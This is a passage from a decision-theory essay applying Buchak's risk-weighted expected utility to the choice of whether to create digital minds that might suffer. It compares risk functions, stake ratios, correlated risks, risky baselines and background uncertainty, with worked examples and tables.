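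The formula also gives the right answer for expected utility. If c = ½, both limits equal ε, so a chooser with a convex risk function who is risk-neutral about a coin flip must be risk-neutral about every other bet. For Neth's Bob, c = 0.1. If his risk function is convex, his critical ratio at ε = 1% could be anywhere from 0.25 to 55.

The upper limit on w holds only if the risk function is convex. Easwaran discusses the Hurwicz criterion, which gives fixed weights to the best and worst outcomes and ignores the rest. A chooser who gives the best outcome a weight of 1/6 has r(p) = 1/6 for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Her function isn't convex, because it jumps at 0 as well as at 1. She agrees with the other five about the coin flip, but her critical stake ratio is 0.2 at any ε, below the limit of 0.49.

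Because the range is wide, a cap on caution about coin flips settles the choice about digital minds only in extreme cases. At ε = 1%, a chooser whose r(½) is exactly 1/6 should abstain if the stake ratio is above 59, whatever the shape of her convex function. No chooser within Buchak's limit should abstain if the ratio is below 0.49, meaning that the flourishing would be more than about twice as good as the suffering would be bad. Between those figures, knowing that a chooser's r(½) is 1/6 isn't enough to determine whether she should abstain.

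Asking about a more likely prize narrows the range of critical stake ratios. Suppose the same chooser would also pay 76 cents for a 90% chance of a dollar, as someone with the power function in the table would. If we draw the chords through that point instead, the critical ratio lies between about 8.6 and 41 at ε = 1%. At ε = one in a million, it still ranges from about 10 to 419,000. To learn what a chooser should do about a remote catastrophe, we have to ask her about bets she is almost as sure to win as she is to avoid the catastrophe.

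Philosophers' examples of risk functions seldom involve probabilities that close to certainty. Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher who gains the same pleasure from each new species she sees. If she has a power function with k = 1.5, a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species is worth as much to her as a guarantee of about 35, and an 80% chance is worth about 72. A birdwatcher with a proportional hazards function could agree about the 50% chance but value the 80% chance at about 64. The two would seem to have fairly similar attitudes to risk, but in the gamble on digital minds at ε = 1%, the critical stake ratio is 66 with the power function and 17 with the proportional hazards function.

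### What happens as the catastrophe becomes less likely

Since developers might be able to lower ε, it matters how quickly w falls when they do. That depends on how steeply the risk function rises as p approaches 1.

If r has a finite slope s at 1, then w ≈ sε for small ε, which generalizes the approximation w ≈ kε for power functions. Because r is convex, w never exceeds sε. The slope is 1.67 for the expected shortfall function in the table, 2.585 for the power function and 3.35 for the exponential function. Making the catastrophe ten times less likely makes its weight about ten times smaller, as it would under expected utility. The critical stake ratio is roughly the expected utility figure divided by s, so for these three functions it stays within a factor of about three and a half of that figure, however small ε becomes.

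The slope of the proportional hazards function at p is a(1 − p)^(a − 1), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The catastrophe weight still falls to zero, but slowly. With a = 0.263, the catastrophe has to become about 14 times less likely for its weight to halve.

If the risk function jumps at 1, the weight on suffering does not approach zero as ε does. For the jump function in the table, the weight is (2 + ε)/3, which is always more than two thirds. A chooser with this function should therefore abstain at any ε above zero if the suffering would be more than half as bad as the flourishing would be good.

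The next table gives the catastrophe probability below which each chooser should create digital minds.

| Decision rule | ε must be below, if B/G = 1 | ε must be below, if B/G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50% | 9.1% |
| Expected shortfall | 30% | 5.5% |
| Power | 24% | 3.6% |
| Exponential | 20% | 2.8% |
| Proportional hazards | 7.2% | 0.011% |
| Jump | No positive ε is low enough | No positive ε is low enough |

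At a stake ratio of 10, reducing ε from 5% to 1% would change the decisions of the chooser with the power function and the chooser with the exponential function. The chooser with the proportional hazards function would wait until the risk fell to about one in 9,100. The chooser with the jump function would see some value in the safety work, because it raises the expected utility part of her calculation, but she would not go ahead unless it eliminated the risk.

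A risk function with an infinite slope at certainty can be less cautious, at the probabilities that matter, than one with a finite slope. A proportional hazards function with a = 0.9 is mild, with r(½) = 0.46. At ε = 1% its critical stake ratio is 62, compared with 38 for the power function in the table. At one in a million the order reverses, and the ratios are about 251,000 for the proportional hazards function and 387,000 for the power function.

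A finite slope does not guarantee moderation either. A function could equal p/3 until p is one billionth short of 1 and then rise in a straight line to 1. Its slope at the end would be finite, at about 667 million, but for any ε above one in a billion it would give the same critical stake ratio as the jump function. A particular decision depends on the average slope between 1 − ε and 1. A chooser should abstain at a stake ratio of 10 only if that average is above 1/(11ε), which is about 9 when ε is 1% and about 91,000 when ε is one in a million. In the second case, if she held all but one of a million lottery tickets, the last ticket would have to be worth more to her than about 91,000 tickets at their average value.

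### Do continuity and strict increase rule anything out?

In her book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak requires the risk function to be continuous (no jumps) and strictly increasing (never flat). Pettigrew and Neth adopt both conditions. In her paper *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak requires only that the function never fall.

Requiring a convex risk function to be continuous and strictly increasing excludes very little. A convex risk function is always continuous below 1, so continuity only rules out a jump at certainty, as in the jump function. Once a convex function starts to rise it can't level off, so strict increase only rules out a flat stretch at the beginning, as in expected shortfall. Maximin violates both conditions, while the power, exponential and proportional hazards functions satisfy both.

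There is a good reason to require a strictly increasing risk function. As Buchak points out, it guarantees that a better chance of a good outcome always makes a gamble better. The chooser who averages over the worst 60% has no such guarantee. If one plan has a 70% chance of a result worth 100 and a 30% chance of nothing, and another has a 30% chance of 1,000, a 40% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of nothing, she values both at 50, because the improvement falls entirely within the best 40% of outcomes, which she ignores. Easwaran connects strict increase with Buchak's idea of decision theory as reasoning about means and ends. If I care about an end, any possibility of getting more of it should count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

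Neth's method of measurement also requires the risk function to be strictly increasing. The expected shortfall chooser doesn't mind whether a prize depends on an event with a 10% probability or one with a 30% probability, since both probabilities get zero weight. We could not infer from her indifference that she thinks the events are equally likely.

But the condition hardly affects the choice about digital minds. A risk function that mixes 99.9% expected shortfall with 0.1% expected utility is strictly increasing, and its critical stake ratio at ε = 1% is still about 59.

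Continuity is harder to justify. De Giorgi and Mahmoud's survey *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2016) says that economists often assume continuity of preferences for technical reasons, because it helps to prove that a utility function can represent preferences over infinitely many options. That reason doesn't apply to the jump function, because the REU formula already assigns a number to every gamble. Neth uses continuity to recover the whole risk function from its values at fractions such as 99/100. A convex function can be recovered from those values without the assumption, because it is already continuous below 1 and its value at 1 is known.

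Neth also calls it natural for an event's weight to vary continuously with its probability, and the lottery supports this. A chooser with the jump function would pay $1 for all the tickets in a lottery of a million and 33 cents for all but one. The last ticket is worth about two million times as much to her as any of the others, although it is no more likely to win. She could reply that only the last ticket brings a guarantee, which is what she wants. Many people will find that reply unconvincing when the alternative is a 99.9999% chance, but it isn't incoherent.

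The argument from means and ends doesn't count against her. Her function is strictly increasing, so she ranks a gamble higher whenever one of its possible outcomes improves. Easwaran shows that even absolute priority for the worst outcome can meet this requirement, if we allow infinite weights. One of his examples replaces r(p) with −log(1 − p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1. A chooser with this function always prefers the gamble with the better worst outcome. If the worst outcomes are equally good, she compares the rest of the two gambles, and any improvement there counts. This second chooser would refuse to create digital minds at any ε above zero and any stake ratio. But if two plans differed only in how good the flourishing would be, she would prefer the plan with better flourishing, while a chooser who follows maximin would be indifferent.

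If we divide its weights by a, the proportional hazards family also approaches Easwaran's function as a shrinks to zero. This division leaves every ranking unchanged, so a continuous, bounded family of functions gradually approaches complete priority for the worst case.

The strongest case for continuity comes from one of Buchak's axioms, Small Event Continuity, which Easwaran describes as ensuring that no event has infinite weight. Whenever one gamble is better than another, the axiom requires that we can divide the possibilities into finitely many events, each so small that changing what happens in any one of them, even to something terrible, would not reverse the ranking. Certain flourishing is better than abstention, so the axiom implies that creating digital minds would still be better if vast suffering occurred in some sufficiently small event. However bad the suffering would be, some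 positive ε is therefore low enough to accept.

That claim is substantive and plausible, but the chooser with the jump function denies it when the stake ratio is above one half. Someone who believes that no chance of vast suffering, however small, is worth taking has no reason to accept the axiom unless she already doubts her view.

Even if she accepted it, she could switch to the continuous function that equals p/3 until the last billionth and make the same choices as before at every ε above one in a billion. A condition would have to restrict how steep the function can be to limit her caution in practice. For example, if the slope could never exceed 10, a 1% chance of vast suffering would have a weight of at most 10%, and no convex risk function would support abstention at a stake ratio below 9.

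## How unlikely flourishing and shared causes of suffering change the verdict

In the two-outcome gamble, flourishing is almost certain, so the verdict depends only on the risk function's values near p = 1. If flourishing is unlikely, the verdict also depends on the function's values at low probabilities. As Thoma (2019) notes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, very good but unlikely outcomes add less to a gamble's value for a risk-averse chooser than under expected utility.

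### A small chance of flourishing

Suppose that creating digital minds has a 1% chance of vast suffering, worth −1, and a 10% chance of vast flourishing, worth +1. The other 89% of the probability goes to results about as good as abstaining, worth 0. The chooser gets at least −1 for certain, climbs to 0 with probability 0.99 and climbs again to 1 with probability 0.10, so

REU of creating = −1 + r(0.99) + r(0.10).

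Grouping the terms by outcome, as in the beach example, gives the following weights for three power functions.

| Outcome | Probability (k = 1) | Weight, k = 1.5 | Weight, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast suffering, −1 | 0.01 | 0.0150 | 0.0199 |
| Little change, 0 | 0.89 | 0.9534 | 0.9701 |
| Vast flourishing, +1 | 0.10 | 0.0316 | 0.0100 |
| REU | +0.09 | +0.017 | −0.010 |

The chooser should abstain once k passes about 1.76, compared with about 69 when the stakes were the same but the chance of flourishing was 99%.

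Raising k from 1 to 2 lowers the gamble's value by 0.0999. Most of that drop, 0.09, comes from the reduced weight on flourishing, and the other 0.0099 comes from the extra weight on suffering.

One intuitive way to read the last column is that someone with r(p) = p² values a gamble as if she would run it twice, independently, and keep the worse result. She would end up with flourishing only if both runs produced it, which has a probability of 1%, but with suffering if at least one run produced it, which has a probability of 1.99%.

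If q is the probability of flourishing and every outcome between the two extremes is worth 0, the critical stake ratio is r(q)/w. The next table compares the five risk functions with r(½) = 1/6.

| Risk function | Critical stake ratio, flourishing 99% likely | Critical stake ratio, flourishing 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | 59 | 0 |
| Power | 38 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 29 | 0.48 |
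| Proportional hazards | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| Jump | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Expected shortfall goes from the least cautious of the five to the most cautious. It gives no weight to the best 40% of the distribution, which now contains all of the flourishing, so it favors abstention if there is any chance of suffering.

A chooser's attitude to a coin flip also settles more than it did before. If her risk function is convex and r(½) = 1/6, then r(0.10) is at most 0.033 and the catastrophe weight is at least 0.0167, so her critical ratio is at most 2, compared with 10 under expected utility. For any stake ratio between 2 and 10, she should abstain and an expected utility maximizer should go ahead, whatever the exact shape of her function.

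With a 1% chance of equally bad suffering, a chooser with k = 2 needs a chance of flourishing above 14% to favor creating a digital mind. If the suffering would be ten times as bad as the flourishing would be good, she needs 45%, compared with 10% under expected utility. Pettigrew relies on the same discounting of unlikely good outcomes in his model of human extinction, where the long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000.

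### Modest and vast flourishing

Someone might object that 89% of the probability should not go to a result worth nothing. Suppose it goes to a modestly good future instead, worth m on a scale where vast flourishing is worth 1. With k = 2, creating digital minds is then worth

−0.0099 + 0.9701m.

A modest future worth a little over 1% of the vast one is enough to make the gamble better than abstaining. But the case for astronomical stakes rests on the vast future containing many thousands or millions of times as much good as an ordinary one, so an ordinary good future would fall well short of that threshold. A few million contented digital minds, for example, would count as roughly 0 next to a future with trillions. The earlier calculations therefore hold only if "a large chance of flourishing" means a large chance of the very good outcome that G stands for, rather than of something mildly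 good.

Combining the two kinds of flourishing can reverse a verdict. Suppose there is an 89% chance of modest flourishing worth 1, a 10% chance of vast flourishing worth 100 and a 1% chance of suffering worth −200. Given that the minds flourish at all, the average value is 11. A chooser with k = 2 who treats the gamble as a 99% chance of 11 gets

0.9801 × 11 − 0.0199 × 200 = 6.8,

and she creates the minds. If she keeps the two levels apart, she gets

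−200 + 0.9801 × 201 + 0.01 × 99 = −2.0,

and she abstains. The expected utility is 8.89 on both descriptions.

Averaging always errs in this direction for a chooser with a convex risk function, because it hides some of the spread between outcomes and she never likes extra spread. If G and B in the two-outcome gamble are averages over many possible futures, the critical stake ratios calculated for it are upper limits, and the true ones may be much lower.

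Averages can also hide spread within the suffering outcome. For example, a 1% chance of suffering worth −100 on average could consist of a 0.9% chance of −10 and a 0.1% chance of −910. With k = 2, separating these two levels changes the contribution of suffering from −1.99 to about −2.00. With the proportional hazards function in the table, the contribution changes from about −30 to −149, because that function's slope increases without limit as the probability approaches 1.

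### How finely to describe the outcomes

Replacing a group of outcomes with its own risk-weighted value, rather than its average, doesn't generally preserve the gamble's value either. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which is worth 5/9 to someone with r(p) = p². The two lower outcomes alone form an even bet between 0 and 1, which is worth ¼ to her. If we replace both with ¼, the gamble has a two-thirds chance of ¼ and a one-third chance of 2, and its value falls to 4/9.

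(Power functions allow one shortcut. Combining the two upper outcomes at their risk-weighted value of 1.25 gives 4/9 × 1.25 = 5/9, the right answer, because squaring a product of probabilities is the same as multiplying their squares. The other families of functions lack this property.)

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, explains why such substitutions fail. Under her theory, a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on everything else that might happen. We therefore have to apply the risk function to final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on any further facts. Buchak accepts that this requires a chooser to know more before deciding, but she sees it as an advantage of the theory because the extra facts are the ones that matter.

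Thoma and Weisberg think the requirement undermines the best-known argument for the theory. In the Allais choices, the value of the certain million dollars is spread over many possible lives, because a person who has it can still fall ill or lose a child. They model each prize as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where the million adds 1 and five million adds 2. With r(p) = p², the "certain" million is then worth 0.887 and the riskier option 0.900, so the chooser takes the risk that most people refuse. They searched power functions r(p) = pᵏ with k from 1 to 10 and found none that produced both of the common choices. Halving the standard deviation makes the common choices possible again for k between about 2.05 and 2.9. But a spread that narrow requires the chooser to be almost certain that no misfortune could cancel out the million, and Thoma and Weisberg do not find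 that credible.

Buchak has two replies. First, she argues that the distribution of a million dollars' value should have a high centre and a thin tail of bad outcomes, rather than a bell shape, because the money mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With that shape, and with five million worth only 1.3 times as much as one million, r(p) = p² gives the common choices again at standard deviations up to about 0.17. She concedes that these figures are speculative. Second, she argues that a thought experiment asks people to take the prizes at face value. They reason that one option is safe and the other isn't, and the theory captures that reasoning even if real money is never completely safe.

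The second reply seems to defend the theory well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use it. A developer deciding whether to create digital minds can't stipulate, as one can in a thought experiment, that every good future is equally good. Thoma and Weisberg also consider letting the chooser decide how much detail matters, but object that the theory's advice would then depend on framing. In the example above, a developer with k = 2 could turn a refusal into an acceptance just by calling both good futures "flourishing".

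They suggest that people who can't list every final outcome would do better to use expected utility, which gives the same answer at any level of detail. They cite Buchak's observation that, under some plausible assumptions, her rule and expected utility lead to nearly the same choices once everything is included. Whether this also holds for digital minds depends largely on whether their fates are independent of one another.

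### Separate risks

In the earlier plan to create a million minds, each happy life is worth 1 and each life of suffering is worth −60. If each mind has an independent 1% chance of suffering, the number who suffer will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000. The total has an expected value of 390,000 and a standard deviation of only about 6,100.

| Risk function | 1% chance that all suffer | Separate 1% chance for each mind |
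|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 390,000 | 390,000 |
| Power, k = 2 | −213,900 | about 387,000 |
| Proportional hazards | −17 million | about 381,000 |
| p/3 until the last billionth, then a steep rise to 1 | −40 million | about 365,000 |
| Jump | −40 million | −40 million |

Every continuous function in the table now comes close to expected utility. The chooser with the jump function still abstains, because a million independent misfortunes could in principle all happen. That has a probability of one in ten to the power of two million, but the jump function still gives it a weight of two thirds. A continuous function could imitate the jump when all the minds shared one fate, but it can't here, because the total is still about 350,000 even in the worst billionth of cases.

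In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves a general result of this kind. If one option has a higher expected value than another, then for any continuous risk function, enough independent repetitions of the first have a higher REU than the same number of repetitions of the second. Creating each mind can count as one repetition. A chooser with k = 2 would refuse to create a single mind on the terms above but would accept a batch of about 60.

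The number of minds she would need depends on how favourable the terms are. If a life of suffering were 98 times as bad as a happy life is good, each mind would have an expected value of just 0.01, and she would need about 309,000. At 99 times, the expected value is 0 and no number is enough. Wilkinson stresses such exceptions. For any finite number of repetitions, some risk function is cautious enough to still give a different verdict from expected utility.

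Thoma (2019) uses the same mathematics to argue that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative to expected utility. Someone with r(p) = p² refuses a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but accepts a package of three or more such bets. Thoma argues that because life is a long series of risky choices, someone who plans her choices as a whole and keeps to the plan will behave almost as if she were risk-neutral. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a similar case for moral decisions and exempts only the most risk-averse people.

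Wilkinson replies that however many other gambles a person will face, there are stakes high enough for her risk function to matter, and he thinks those are the cases in which it matters most that a moral theory is right. Creating digital minds would be one of those cases if a single event decided how they all fared, because nobody faces many other gambles of that size to set against it.

If the risks are independent, it matters who makes the decision. A person who creates one mind at a time and considers each separately would refuse every time, even though she would accept the whole batch. Thoma's *Risk imposition by artificial agents* describes a similar conflict over machines such as self-driving cars. In one case, a machine can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. A cautious human driver might reasonably save the one. But a designer who sets the rule for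 100 independent cases can expect to save 150 people instead of 100 by always choosing the risky option, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. A company that creates millions of digital minds is in the designer's position, provided the minds' fates are independent.

### Which description fits copied minds

Copies of one program share a design, so if the design causes suffering, it probably does so in every copy. Each design therefore counts as one gamble, however many copies are made. With ten designs, 100,000 copies of each, and a separate 1% risk for each design, the plan is worth about −164,000 to a chooser with k = 2. That is only a little better than the −213,900 for a single design. She would need about 60 unrelated designs before going ahead.

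Exact copies of a program can be treated differently, because one may work for a kind person and another for a cruel one, so some of the risk is separate even among them. Suppose half a percentage point of the 1% risk comes from a flaw that affects every mind and the rest from separate misfortunes. The plan is then worth about 86,000, and the chooser with k = 2 accepts it. She abstains once the shared part rises above about 0.64 of a percentage point. The expected number of suffering minds is 10,000 however the 1% is split.

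The other procedure Mogensen describes is to apply the risk function to each mind separately. The split makes no difference under this procedure, because each mind faces a 1% risk in every version.

Much of the present uncertainty about digital minds seems to be shared across many of them. Whether a certain kind of computation can feel anything, or whether a common training method is painful, has the same answer for every mind built that way. Using several designs gives little protection if all their builders make the same mistake about consciousness. Even how users treat these minds has common causes, since the same laws and market pressures would affect millions of users at once.

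Shulman and Bostrom expect developers to delete old minds often and replace them with copies of the newest edition. A correction could therefore spread as fast as a flaw, but this would limit the harm only if someone detected the flaw.

It is also unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or only another instance of the person it was copied from. If copies with identical experiences counted as one person, a million of them would add far less happiness or suffering than a million separate lives. Their lives would also, by definition, go equally well or badly, so creating more of them would not spread the risk.

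To value a realistic plan, a chooser can start with the unknown facts that all the minds share. For each possible combination of these facts, the minds' separate risks largely average out, so the total is nearly certain. She then applies her risk function to the gamble over those totals. If the minds are copied from a few designs, that gamble could be close to the original one, with a small chance that nearly all of them suffer.

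## What changes when abstaining is itself a gamble

So far, abstaining has had a guaranteed value of 0. But for most real choosers, abstaining is also a gamble, because they can't stop other people from creating digital minds. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that someone probably would this century, and some of those minds might suffer on a vast scale whatever any one developer decides.

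Buchak distinguishes a flat status quo, which has a single certain value, from one that is itself a gamble. The distinction doesn't matter under expected utility, because we can replace an uncertain baseline with its average and still get the right answer. That replacement can give the wrong answer under Buchak's rule, as can averaging other groups of outcomes.

In one of her examples, a donor has $200 to give to two charities, A and B. Each $100 does 1 unit of good, or 2 if the charity works well, and each charity has an independent 50% chance of working well. If the status quo has the same value whatever happens, a donor with r(p) = p² values giving everything to one charity at 2.5 and splitting the money at 2.625, so the donor splits it. Now suppose that a disease may be present, which would lower the value of the status quo by 3, and that charity A's vitamins work well exactly when it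 is. Giving everything to A is then worth 1.25 and splitting is worth 0.875, so the donor gives everything to A. The gift to A works as insurance because it does the most good when the status quo is worst.

### How an existing risk can reverse the verdict

The proportional hazards function with a = 0.263 shows how much the baseline can matter. It gives a 1% chance of catastrophe a weight of 0.298. Let G = 1 and B = 10. In the first pair of options below, abstaining is certain to yield 0. In the second, there is already a 1% chance of vast suffering from some other source, and creating digital minds raises the chance to 2%.

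| Baseline | Option | Chance of suffering (−10) | Value otherwise | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain | Create | 1% | 1 | −2.28 |
| Risky | Abstain | 1% | 0 | −2.98 |
| Risky | Create | 2% | 1 | −2.93 |

The chooser should abstain if the baseline is certain and create the minds if it is risky, although creating them adds one percentage point of risk in both cases. An expected utility maximizer would see almost no difference between the two cases, because creating the minds gains her 0.89 when the baseline is certain and 0.88 when it is risky.

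The verdict changes because the proportional hazards function is steep near certainty. The first percentage point of risk has a weight of 0.298, but a second point raises the weight only to 0.357, an increase of 0.060. If the outcome of abstaining is certain, the chance of flourishing adds 0.70 and the risk of suffering subtracts 2.98. If abstaining is itself risky, the chance of flourishing adds 0.64 and the extra risk of suffering subtracts only 0.60.

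In general, let w₀ be the catastrophe weight if she abstains and w₁ the weight if she creates the minds. The critical stake ratio is then

(1 − w₁)/(w₁ − w₀),

which reduces to the earlier formula when w₀ is 0. The next table applies it to the five functions with r(½) = 1/6.

| Risk function | Critical stake ratio, risk rises from 0 to 1% | Critical stake ratio, risk rises from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
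| Expected utility | 99 | 98 |
| Expected shortfall | 59 | 58 |
| Power | 38 | 38 |
| Exponential | 29 | 29 |
| Proportional hazards | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Jump | 0.49 | 98 |

The baseline matters a great deal for the two functions that led to abstention at low stake ratios, but hardly at all for those with a moderate slope near certainty. The jump function gives extra weight only to the worst outcome. If vast suffering is possible either way, the worst outcome is the same for both options and its extra weight cancels out, so a chooser with this function ranks them by expected utility. Someone who abstains because no chance of vast suffering is worth taking therefore loses that reason once she accepts that the chance exists even if she abstains.

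The reversal at a stake ratio of 10 is narrow and requires an existing risk of at least about 0.85%. If the existing risk were 5%, the critical ratio for adding another percentage point would be about 23.

These figures also assume that a second source of suffering would make the same catastrophe more likely without making it worse. That could be true if whoever builds digital minds will fill all the available hardware with them. But the chooser's minds might instead add to the suffering. Suppose that other people's project has a 1% chance of causing suffering worth −10 and is otherwise worth 0, while hers has the usual 1% chance of −10 and 99% chance of 1. If the two risks are independent and the values add up, the proportional hazards function values going ahead at −3.75 and abstaining still at −2.98, so she should abstain.

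If both projects fail for the same reason, going ahead is worth −5.25, which is 2.28 less than abstaining, the same difference as when the baseline was certain. Under Buchak's rule, the values of two gambles add up when they do well and badly in the same circumstances, so an existing gamble of this kind doesn't affect the choice. Developers' projects would be linked in this way if they all made the same mistake about consciousness.

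### If someone else would create the minds anyway

Developers often say that if they don't build something, a competitor will. Taken literally, this would mean that creating digital minds doesn't raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 1% whatever the chooser does, and that creating the minds makes the outcome better by G whenever there is no catastrophe. Creating them has an REU of −B + r(0.99)(B + G), and abstaining has an REU of −B + r(0.99)B. The difference is r(0.99)G, which is never negative, so no risk function favours abstaining, and every function with r(0.99) > 0 favours creating the minds.

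This is a case of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that Buchak's theory respects stochastic dominance, as do nearly all other theories of rational choice that philosophers discuss. With a strictly increasing risk function, Buchak's theory always ranks the dominant option higher.

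Creating digital minds could even reduce the chance of catastrophe, for example if a careful developer discovered how to detect suffering and others adopted the method. If this halved an existing 1% risk, creating the minds would be worth −1.73 under the proportional hazards function, compared with −2.98 for abstaining. Creating them would then act as insurance, so it would appeal most to the choosers who would otherwise be most reluctant to do it.

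The argument depends on the claim that another project adds no risk, which is hard to establish and convenient for the developer to believe. If the project adds some risk, the verdict depends on the risk function again, and may also depend on what each developer expects the others to do. Suppose two developers both use the proportional hazards function. Each project adds 1 to the value of the future if there is no catastrophe, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would leave the total value at −9.

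| Who creates digital minds | REU |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| One | −1.98 |
| Both | −1.93 |

Each developer should do what it expects the other to do, whether that is abstaining or going ahead, but both would prefer that neither went ahead. If each has good reason to expect the other to abstain, they can get that result without a binding treaty, because neither gains by going ahead alone.

Buchak asks whether each charitable donor should treat other people's gifts as part of the status quo or whether donors should ask what they can achieve together. Developers face the same choice. The outcome of abstaining varies less for an industry deciding as a group than for any of its members, so the industry may have reason to abstain even when no single company does.

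### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

The baseline also includes everything else of value in the universe, most of which has nothing to do with digital minds. Tarsney shows that under certain conditions this background value makes a large difference, even though the chooser can't affect it.

He separates an option's own payoff from a background payoff, which is the value the world would contain regardless of the choice. The two payoffs must add up to the total, and the background payoff must be independent of which option the chooser takes and how that option turns out. The probabilities of extreme background payoffs must also fall no faster than exponentially. If these conditions hold and the background payoff is uncertain enough, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the other.

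In the gamble on digital minds, for example, suppose G = 1, B = 10 and ε = 1%, and let x be any total value. Creating the minds lifts the total to x or above if they flourish and the background value is between x − 1 and x. It lowers the total below x if they suffer and the background value is between x and x + 10. The first event has a 99% chance when the background is in a band of width 1, and the second has a 1% chance when it is in a band of width 10. If the background is so spread out that nearby values are about equally likely, the first event is about ten times as probable as the second. Creating the minds therefore gives a better chance of reaching x, whatever x is.

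A fairly modest spread in the background is enough to make creating the minds dominant. If the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, this happens once the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about −9 to 9, a range similar in size to the catastrophe. If B is 60, the range has to widen to about −200 to 200. Once creating the minds is dominant, every strictly increasing risk function recommends it, including the proportional hazards function that rejected the gamble when the baseline was certain.

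Tarsney uses a story to explain how uncertainty about distant galaxies could settle a choice like this, odd as that seems. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will then add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his total, often in the tens of thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the risky option gives him a better chance of reaching whatever total he hopes for.

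Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world should be at least this uncertain. Nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, or therefore on the number of beings in it, and their average welfare could be positive or negative. He treats a spread equal to the value of a billion happy lives as a conservative estimate. The spread has to be comparable with the stakes, so this one would be too small for a gamble involving trillions of digital minds, but he thinks the true figure is much larger.

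Independence is harder to defend for digital minds, because whatever makes a developer's minds suffer could also affect other developers' minds, and even machines built by civilizations elsewhere. Evidence that her minds suffer would then also be evidence that the background is worse. Suppose the background is a Laplace distribution with a 95% range of −15 to 15. Creating the minds is dominant if that background is independent of the gamble, but not if the facts that would make her minds suffer would also lower the value of everything else by more than about 5.

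Losing dominance doesn't make abstention right, but it means that choosers with different risk functions can disagree again. Some of the background, such as the number of biological beings in other galaxies, is presumably independent of how machines feel. If the uncertainty about that part were wide enough, it could restore the dominance.

Other assumptions are open to dispute. Someone who thinks that extra happy lives matter less in a world that already has many would deny that the payoffs are additive. If the universe is infinite, as Tarsney acknowledges it may well be, it is unclear how to compare totals.

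His result is also weaker when an option's appeal depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit. In one example, an option has a 50% chance of costing one life and some smaller chance of saving two. With a background whose 95% range is −500 to 500 lives, the option has the higher expected value once the chance of saving two lives exceeds 25%, and it is dominant from about 25.2%. If it might save 2,000 lives instead, those thresholds become 0.025% and 0.3%, so dominance requires a chance twelve times as high. A plan to create digital minds that depended on a remote chance of astronomical flourishing would need far more background uncertainty to be dominant than one in which flourishing was likely.

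### Caring about the difference one makes

Some people would still say that what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant, because they worry about the suffering that they themselves might cause. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish this attitude from risk aversion about how well the world goes in *On the desire to make a difference*. A person who is risk-averse about the difference she makes compares each outcome with what would have happened had she done nothing. If doing nothing means abstaining, then abstaining makes a difference of 0 in every possible case, so it is no longer a gamble.

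This changes the verdict in the earlier example, where creating digital minds raised the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens whatever she does and another 1% chance that it happens only if she creates the minds. Her difference is 0 in the first case, −10 in the second and 1 the rest of the time. With the proportional hazards function, creating the minds is worth

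−10 + 0.702 × 10 + 0.643 × 1 = −2.34,

so she abstains. A chooser with the same beliefs and the same risk function who cared about the state of the world would create them.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applied Buchak's rule in both ways to charitable projects and found that the results could diverge widely. Its models included projects to reduce existential risk, with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. These were between 5 and roughly 100 times as cost-effective as the best alternatives when the rule was applied to the state of the world. When it was applied to the difference a donor makes, even slight risk aversion made the riskier ones worse than doing nothing. A donor who wanted at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before she would give up saving 10 for certain would fund none of these riskier projects. A power function with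 k of about 1.3 produces that preference. The exact multiples depend on very uncertain estimates of cost and effect.

Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who wants only to make the world better can't be risk-averse in this way. In one of their examples, the total value of the world depends on a coin flip and on which option she chooses.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
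| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

A always adds 10, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. If x is small enough, anyone who is risk-averse about her own contribution prefers A. With r(p) = p², she prefers A whenever x is below 20. But the world ends up at 10 or 20 under A, and at 10 or 20 + x under B, with even chances in each case. If x is 19, she gives up an even chance of 10 or 39 for an even chance of 10 or 20. B stochastically dominates A, so someone who applied a strictly increasing risk function to the state of the world would not choose A.

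The same attitude can also defeat a group's shared purpose. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives while causing a small harm, or take a gamble with an even chance of saving four lives or none. It is certain that exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. With r(p) = p², each gamble is worth only one life to the person taking it, so both play safe, and together they save four lives and cause two harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives and caused no harm. Two developers whose designs relied on opposing theories of consciousness could face a similar choice. Each might shelve a promising design for fear that its theory was wrong, even if building both would certainly produce a better total outcome.

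Greaves and colleagues suggest that people with these preferences may want their own lives to be meaningful, and they do not call such preferences immoral. Someone might also believe that causing suffering is worse than failing to prevent it. That could be a good reason not to create digital minds, but it is a moral claim about causing harm and would apply even to a chooser with no risk aversion.

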